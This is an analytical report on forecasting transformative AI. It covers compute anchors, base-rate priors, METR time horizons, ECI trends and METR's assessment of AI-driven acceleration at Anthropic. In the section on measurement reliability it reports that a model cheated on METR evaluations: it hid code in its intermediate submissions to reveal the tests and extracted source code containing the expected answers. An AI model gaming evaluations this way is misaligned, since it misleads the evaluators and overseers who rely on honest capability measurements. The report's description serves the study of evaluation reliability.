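The requirements in Cotra's table differ by factors of thousands or millions, which seems to make any date hopeless. Exponential growth shrinks these differences. The time to reach a requirement is:

**Years = log(requirement ÷ largest run today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If transformative AI requires 10³¹ FLOP, which is 20,000 times more, reaching it takes log(20,000) ÷ log(15), or about 3.7 years. If it requires 10³⁵ FLOP, reaching it takes about 7.1 years. An error of a factor of 10,000 in the estimated requirement therefore moves the date by only 3.4 years. If effective compute grows only twofold a year, the same error moves the date by about 13 years.

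| Requirement | 15-fold a year | 10.7-fold | 3.6-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 3.7 years | 4.2 | 7.7 | 14 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 7.1 years | 8.1 | 15 | 28 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 12 years | 14 | 26 | 48 |

With 15-fold growth, even the evolution anchor would be reached in 12 years, sooner than the easiest requirement in the table would be with twofold growth. Similarly, Alexander found that the high and low anchors in the original model roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates.

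The compute requirement and the starting point must assume algorithms from the same year. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That would already exceed her lifetime anchor, and if it grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach her medium-horizon anchor in a little under five years.

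The anchor still has some influence. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) reran a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up research. The model's date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to about 2030. The faster growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034, and the rest of the change came from cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That cut depended on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the update says is hard to establish.

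### How fast is effective compute growing?

Physical computation is the easier part to measure. Epoch AI figures in Alexander's retrospective show the computation used in the largest training runs growing 3.6-fold a year, while *Takeoff speeds update*, also using Epoch AI data, puts the growth at four- to fivefold. About 2.5-fold of that comes from higher spending and the rest mainly from cheaper hardware.

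The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain, because researchers must infer it from how well different models perform. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Given this range and the one for physical computation, effective compute could be growing between about 6-fold and 26-fold a year. At those rates, it would grow 10,000-fold in three to five years.

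Better algorithms also may not act as a simple multiplier on computing power. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the individual improvements at small scale and could account for only a small part of the estimated gain. Much of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If so, part of what looks like algorithmic progress results from bigger training runs and would slow down when they stop growing.

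### How long can the growth last?

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It found that electric power was the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of advanced chips. *Takeoff speeds update* lists similar ceilings: about 10²⁹ FLOP for energy, 10³⁰ for chips and data, and 10³¹ for the delays in moving information around a datacenter. These ceilings apply to physical computation, so better algorithms could raise effective compute above them.

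Epoch AI's figure is 400 times a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so growth of four- to fivefold a year would reach it in about four years. Money may run short at around the same time. *Takeoff speeds update* calculates that, after about 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on datacenters to train its next model and about as much again to serve customers. Investors might pay for that if AGI looked very close, but otherwise growth in computation would slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise expected this growth to start slowing in about four years.

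Such a slowdown would split the plausible dates into two groups. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year for four years and twofold a year after that. A requirement of 10³¹ FLOP is still met after 3.7 years, just before growth slows. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is met after about 16 years, rather than the 7.1 it would take without the slowdown. Slower growth of this kind is part of the reason Lifland's forecast has a long tail.

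Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that progress will slow sooner, from 2027. He attributes the recent gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Companies used to spend nearly all their training computation on teaching models to predict text, so reinforcement learning was cheap to expand at first. If it uses 1% of the training budget, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the bill. Once it uses half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole bill 5.5 times larger.

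Ord also points out that some of the improvement comes from letting models generate much more text before they answer. Companies pay for that extra text every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training only once. If he is right, companies have been using up one-off gains, and extrapolating from the last few years overstates what the next increase in computation will achieve. The argument is weaker if reinforcement learning itself becomes more efficient, as text prediction did, or if AI starts to contribute substantially to the research.

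### Starting from base rates

Before his work on takeoff speeds, Davidson wrote a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors", which asked how much a forecaster could conclude without looking at the technology. This imagined forecaster knows little except how long people have tried to build AGI and that they have not succeeded. Davidson defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

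The starting point is a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed *n* times and never succeeded, and every underlying success rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is:

**m ÷ (n + m + 1)**

AI became a field of research in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting each year as an attempt gives 70 failures by 2026, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%.

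The forecaster has to choose when the attempts began and what counts as an attempt, so this method is less objective than it looks. The table shows some possible choices. The last two rows use round numbers for illustration.

| Start | One attempt is | Failures so far | Attempts in next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| 1956 | A month | 840 | 120 | 12% |
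| 2012 | A year | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| 1956 | A tenfold increase in the largest training run | 20 | 4 | 16% |
| 1956 | 1% of all AI research done so far | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference, because the numbers of past and future periods grow in proportion. Starting the count in 2012, when AlexNet made deep learning popular, more than triples the chance because it leaves far fewer failures. The 50% in the last row comes from assuming that researchers will do as much work in the next ten years as in the previous 70. That is plausible for a field that has grown quickly, and it means the long record of failure lowers the chance much less.

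Davidson saw another problem with Laplace's rule. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, so a forecaster in 1956 would have had to give even odds to AGI within a year. He replaced that 50% with a first-trial probability, *f*, which changes the formula to:

**m ÷ (n + m + 1/f − 1)**

Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and put *f* between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, with 1 in 300 as his central value. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten years is then 5.6% at the high end, 2.6% at the central value and 0.9% at the low end, all well below Laplace's 12%. Counting research effort or computation instead of years raises these figures. Weighing these versions together, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

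Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by the same year, so the two methods gave fairly similar estimates at the time. Davidson's figure is most useful as an argument against extreme confidence that AGI will not arrive soon, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand needs a reason beyond the failures so far. It is much less informative about 2026, because when each year counts as an attempt, the formula gives the same answer whether AI systems can barely hold a conversation or can do days of skilled work.

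## What do trends in task length and benchmarks imply?

Forecasters can measure the abilities of existing AI systems over time and extend the trend. The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

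### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. A long task must also be a single piece of work, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

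To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates the length. The AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

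Here *t* is the length of the task for a human, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate, *p*, follows from the same curve:

**Horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes and a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes.

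A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Three doubling times

The table shows some of the models that set the trend. The first five rows come from the January 2026 release, described by METR (2026).

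| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | Very wide, with a poorly constrained upper end |
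| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty made every fitted curve too shallow and exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR 2026), so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table are somewhat too high. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

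Forecasters quote three different doubling times from this series, depending on where they start:

| Doubling time | Models included |
|---|---|
| 196 days, or about 7 months | All since 2019, with the three oldest measured only on an earlier set of tasks |
| 131 days, or about 4 months | Those since 2023, on the current tasks |
| 89 days, or about 3 months | Those since 2024, on the current tasks |

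METR's confidence interval for the middle estimate is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the other two estimates. The seven-month figure includes the slower years before GPT-4. The 89-day figure covers a short period and depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since the same calculation with the earlier tasks gave 109 days. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Four months therefore seems the best single figure, though the pace could change.

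In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

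### From 12 hours to a work-year

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

**Time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)**

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 167 times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, or 7.4 doublings. A work-month of 167 hours is about 14 times that horizon, or 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026 gives these dates:

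| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

An error in the starting point makes little difference to the forecast dates. If the true horizon in February 2026 was six hours, every date would be later by one doubling, or three to seven months.

The target is much harder to interpret. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new contractor. Someone who already knows the code may finish faster, perhaps ten times faster by one estimate. To match a year of that person's work, an AI might need a horizon of 20,000 hours on METR's scale. That adds 3.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the projected date moves from July 2028 to about September 2029.

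But a much shorter horizon might be enough to transform research if people can divide a year-long project into month-long parts. Some of the hardest work would then be choosing the parts and fitting them together, which METR's tasks hardly test. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues could not name the horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### How reliable are the measurements?

Only 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of them. Small changes can therefore greatly alter the result for a strong model. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because those tasks include a handful of machine learning problems on which it scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

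The shape of the curve also means that doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would fall to nine hours, because the fitted curve would drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Errors in the human times probably push the estimate up too, because the tasks that METR thinks are longest will include many whose length it has overestimated.

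METR replies that reasonable alternatives mostly give results within its wide confidence intervals. With only private tasks and a rough adjustment for errors in their length, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes. This is 1.2 doublings below the published figure, which would delay a forecast by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

The larger uncertainty is about tasks that nobody has tested. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. None of those tasks takes more than 30 hours, so a forecast for tasks that take a work-year extends the trend line to tasks nearly 70 times as long as the longest one tested.

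Cheating has made the newest models harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR's staff review suspicious attempts and correct the scores, but the estimated time horizon depends heavily on which attempts they catch and how they count them. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability.

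Many employers would not accept a worker who fails half the time. At 80% success, the horizon is 70 minutes and needs 10.7 doublings to reach a work-year. At the four-month pace, that happens around September 2029, instead of July 2028 for the 50% horizon. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring more reliability delays the date but doesn't change the growth rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

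### Tasks that are cheap to check

People often share METR's chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR rejects that interpretation. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

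Some evidence suggests the trend extends beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, although the starting levels were very different and much of the data was less robust. If AI's time horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its horizon on tidy work, it will reach any given task length on messy work 3.3 doublings later. If the gap keeps growing, the chart can't be used to date progress on messy work.

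Ryan Greenblatt found that the 50% horizon can vary greatly between kinds of task, even within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that for programming tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas, the horizon was about 20 times as long as METR's. He put this horizon between a month and several years as of March 2026. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was a half to a third as long as METR's.

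Greenblatt based this partly on his own tests. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take between three and 30 person-years, with an hour or two of written guidance. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem that others had already optimised well, they made only between a few days and just over a week of progress. They struggled to find good ideas and choose which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

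When work can be checked quickly and automatically, AI companies can use the checks to train a model through reinforcement learning, and the model can use similar checks while it works. It can write tests, try a solution and fix what fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Research often lacks such checks, because testing an idea may require an expensive training run and people may disagree about what the results mean.

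Greenblatt thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. Models also showed weak judgement in METR's November tests. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for agents on real research tasks:

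| Length of task for a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and he finds that the gap is widening.

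OpenAI's figures support him less clearly at 50% success. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon that grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points, but it suggests that agents have improved quickly at hard tasks while still often failing at easy ones. Staff may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

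A fixed 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay will be longer.

### Could the curve get steeper?

If task length grows exponentially, each doubling takes the same time. METR compared several curves in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted the data available then much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Greenblatt thinks progress on easily checked tasks has since become faster than exponential. An AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working on a task indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last.

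Even a small effect of this kind can shift the forecast by months. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about November 2027 instead of July 2028, and becomes infinite by the middle of 2029. The AI Futures Model includes a similar assumption, which is partly why its dates are early.

Other evidence points to slower growth. *METR Time Horizons* interprets the January data as a tenfold increase each year but, like Ord, predicts that the growing cost of reinforcement learning will slow progress. It predicts this will start in 2026 or 2027. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier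 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Leading models crossed that easy stretch between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore come from the tasks in that range rather than from faster progress, which is another reason to be wary of the 89-day figure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI depends less on one set of tasks because Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together. When models master one benchmark, a harder one can therefore extend the scale. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

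In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. More recent estimates are similar. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024 and OpenAI's own calculation of 16.4 since August 2025.

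Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, a gain of eight points a year would double the horizon every seven or eight months, and a gain of 14 to 16.4 points a year would double it about every four months. These doubling times are close to METR's older and newer trends, which gives some support to the arithmetic. But both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score, so both could overstate progress on other work.

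The change in 2024 roughly coincides with the first reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and warned that other tasks may not have seen the same speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but that METR notes this index also measures easily verified tasks.

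Any claim of acceleration also assumes that each additional ECI point represents the same increase in ability, as each additional degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Nobody has shown this for ECI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to every current measure of AI. A change in slope could come partly from how the index is built, so it is stronger evidence of acceleration when people also see the change in finished work.

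### What does a saturated benchmark show?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, became saturated in September 2026. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. This is strong evidence that AI can solve very difficult problems when someone has stated them precisely and the answer can be checked, but the test does not require a model to decide which problem is worth solving.

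ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software specific to OpenAI's models, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Even the lower score is far above the best result at the test's launch in March 2026, which was 0.5% according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation says that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, because the test's closed and predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

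Tests closer to ordinary work give lower results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of the ECI. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best model scored 12%.

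These low scores are weak evidence for long timelines. Researchers often choose tasks for a new benchmark because current models fail them, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. Companies can train on puzzles like ARC-AGI-3's and check the answers automatically, whereas Epoch AI had to compare the models' work with what it expects from its staff. A fast rise on a test like Epoch AI's would be better evidence that the trends in time horizons and the ECI extend to most cognitive work.

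## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Extending a trend assumes that its causes stay the same. If AI systems take over part of the work of developing better ones, the trend could steepen, and forecasts based on it would predict too late a date. Labour uplift is how many times more productive researchers or engineers are with AI than without it. It is easy to confuse with AI-attributable acceleration, which is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. This acceleration is usually much smaller than labour uplift, because progress also depends on computing power.

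In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. The result is a poor guide to the far stronger models of late 2026, and METR has found the trial hard to repeat because many developers now avoid tasks they might have to do without AI. But the trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

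### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

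The team held about 15 interviews and examined records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores. Some of the scores came from three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason.

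METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's later, unreleased models make it harder to believe that its progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document describing that model's abilities and risks.

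The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR combined the measurement with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and most but not all of the METR staff who worked on the project agree with it.

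### Is AI the cause?

Companies can improve their models faster by spending more on training, so METR considered computing power as an alternative explanation for the steeper trend. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and the earlier trend includes the effect of that growth. Compute could explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. METR examined the company's figures and is confident that this was not the cause.

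A single unusually large model could still have produced a one-off gain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility for Mythos Preview, which was in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models, according to leaked information. If the gain was a one-off, later models might return to a slower pace of progress once compute was back on trend.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) tested a version of this idea against METR's data. After allowing for a jump at Mythos Preview, dprkay found that progress was still 1.63 times as fast afterwards as before. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later gave 1.69. On these figures, the jump accounts for about a quarter to a third of the extra speed. The plots contain few models and have large error bars, so how much of the extra speed was temporary remains uncertain.

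METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when progress first sped up, and that AI's share has grown since. Hiring may be one of those other causes. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

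Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The 80% is therefore an estimate of how much of the speed-up would disappear without AI assistance, not of how much of the research AI does.

### From twofold to 1.7-fold

Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's estimates that AI alone is speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. A simple calculation gives about the same figure if AI's effect multiplies with the effects of other causes:

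**AI-attributable acceleration = (overall acceleration)^(AI's share)**

With a twofold acceleration and an 80% share, this is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Other causes supply the remaining factor of 1.15. If the effects add instead, AI's contribution makes progress 1.8 times as fast, so this choice matters little. The inputs matter more:

| Overall acceleration | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% |
|---|---|---|
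| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

A 1.7-fold acceleration would put Anthropic five months ahead of the pace in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario.

A 1.7-fold *labour uplift* would be much less important. The reason is in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Her argument has two steps:

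1. AI assistance mainly speeds up the search for better algorithms, not the growth of training compute. For effective compute to grow twice as fast overall, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour.

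Cotra's figures imply that algorithms normally provide between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. If *s* is that share and *L* is the labour uplift, her two steps give:

**Overall speed-up = 1 + s × (√L − 1)**

| Labour uplift | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 1.15–1.2 |
| 2-fold | 1.2–1.3 |
| 4-fold | 1.5–1.7 |
| 9-fold | 2.0–2.3 |
| 12-fold | 2.2–2.6 |

On this model, a 1.7-fold labour uplift speeds up overall progress by only 15–20%. Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires a labour uplift of about four- to sixfold. Cotra thinks the required uplift may now be nearer tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher having ten days to work in each calendar day. This would help much more than giving each of them nine assistants, who would need instructions and get in one another's way.

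The model is simple, and its square root comes from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, the same acceleration would require an even larger labour uplift. Anyone who finds a four- to tenfold uplift implausible therefore has a reason to doubt that AI is responsible for most of a doubling.

Some informed observers found it implausible. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that Anthropic's technical staff gained as much from AI as they would from doing all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, which corresponds in the table to a labour uplift of about two or less.

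### Why the staff's own figures count for little

Anthropic's employees report a gain large enough to fit Cotra's estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had put the figure at about 6 times with Claude Mythos 5.

METR still treats the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. Employees answered with little effort, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. Employees may also count work they would not have bothered to do without AI.

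The wording of the question also makes a large difference. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent said that it made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In another document from May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

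Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) analyzed what the increase implied and found that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In the table above, a twofold uplift would speed up overall progress by 20–30%, so the code figures support some acceleration but don't come close to proving that the pace of overall progress has doubled.

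### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted an assessment of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its reasons for attributing so much of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

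Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the case for acceleration is stronger than the public version. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR considers it far from ideal that the public has to rely so much on its judgement.

Because AECI favours tasks that are easy to verify, a doubled growth rate on the index could mean a smaller speed-up in judgement or research taste. METR also found that it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

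Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look faster. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of it, the acceleration due to AI is only about 1.3.

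The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a related objection in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may simply have expanded the same kind of reinforcement learning a year later.

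This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It can also account for OpenAI's faster pace continuing after 2024. METR believes AI has since become the main cause, but the evidence for that is redacted.

Other companies' results could help decide between the two explanations. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should be accelerating again too. But the growth OpenAI calculates for its own ECI score since August 2025 is only modestly faster than the frontier's growth since late 2024. That somewhat favours nostalgebraist's reading, although OpenAI may be using AI less effectively than Anthropic or may have better unreleased models. METR studied only Anthropic and cannot say which of these is true.

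### What Anthropic has said

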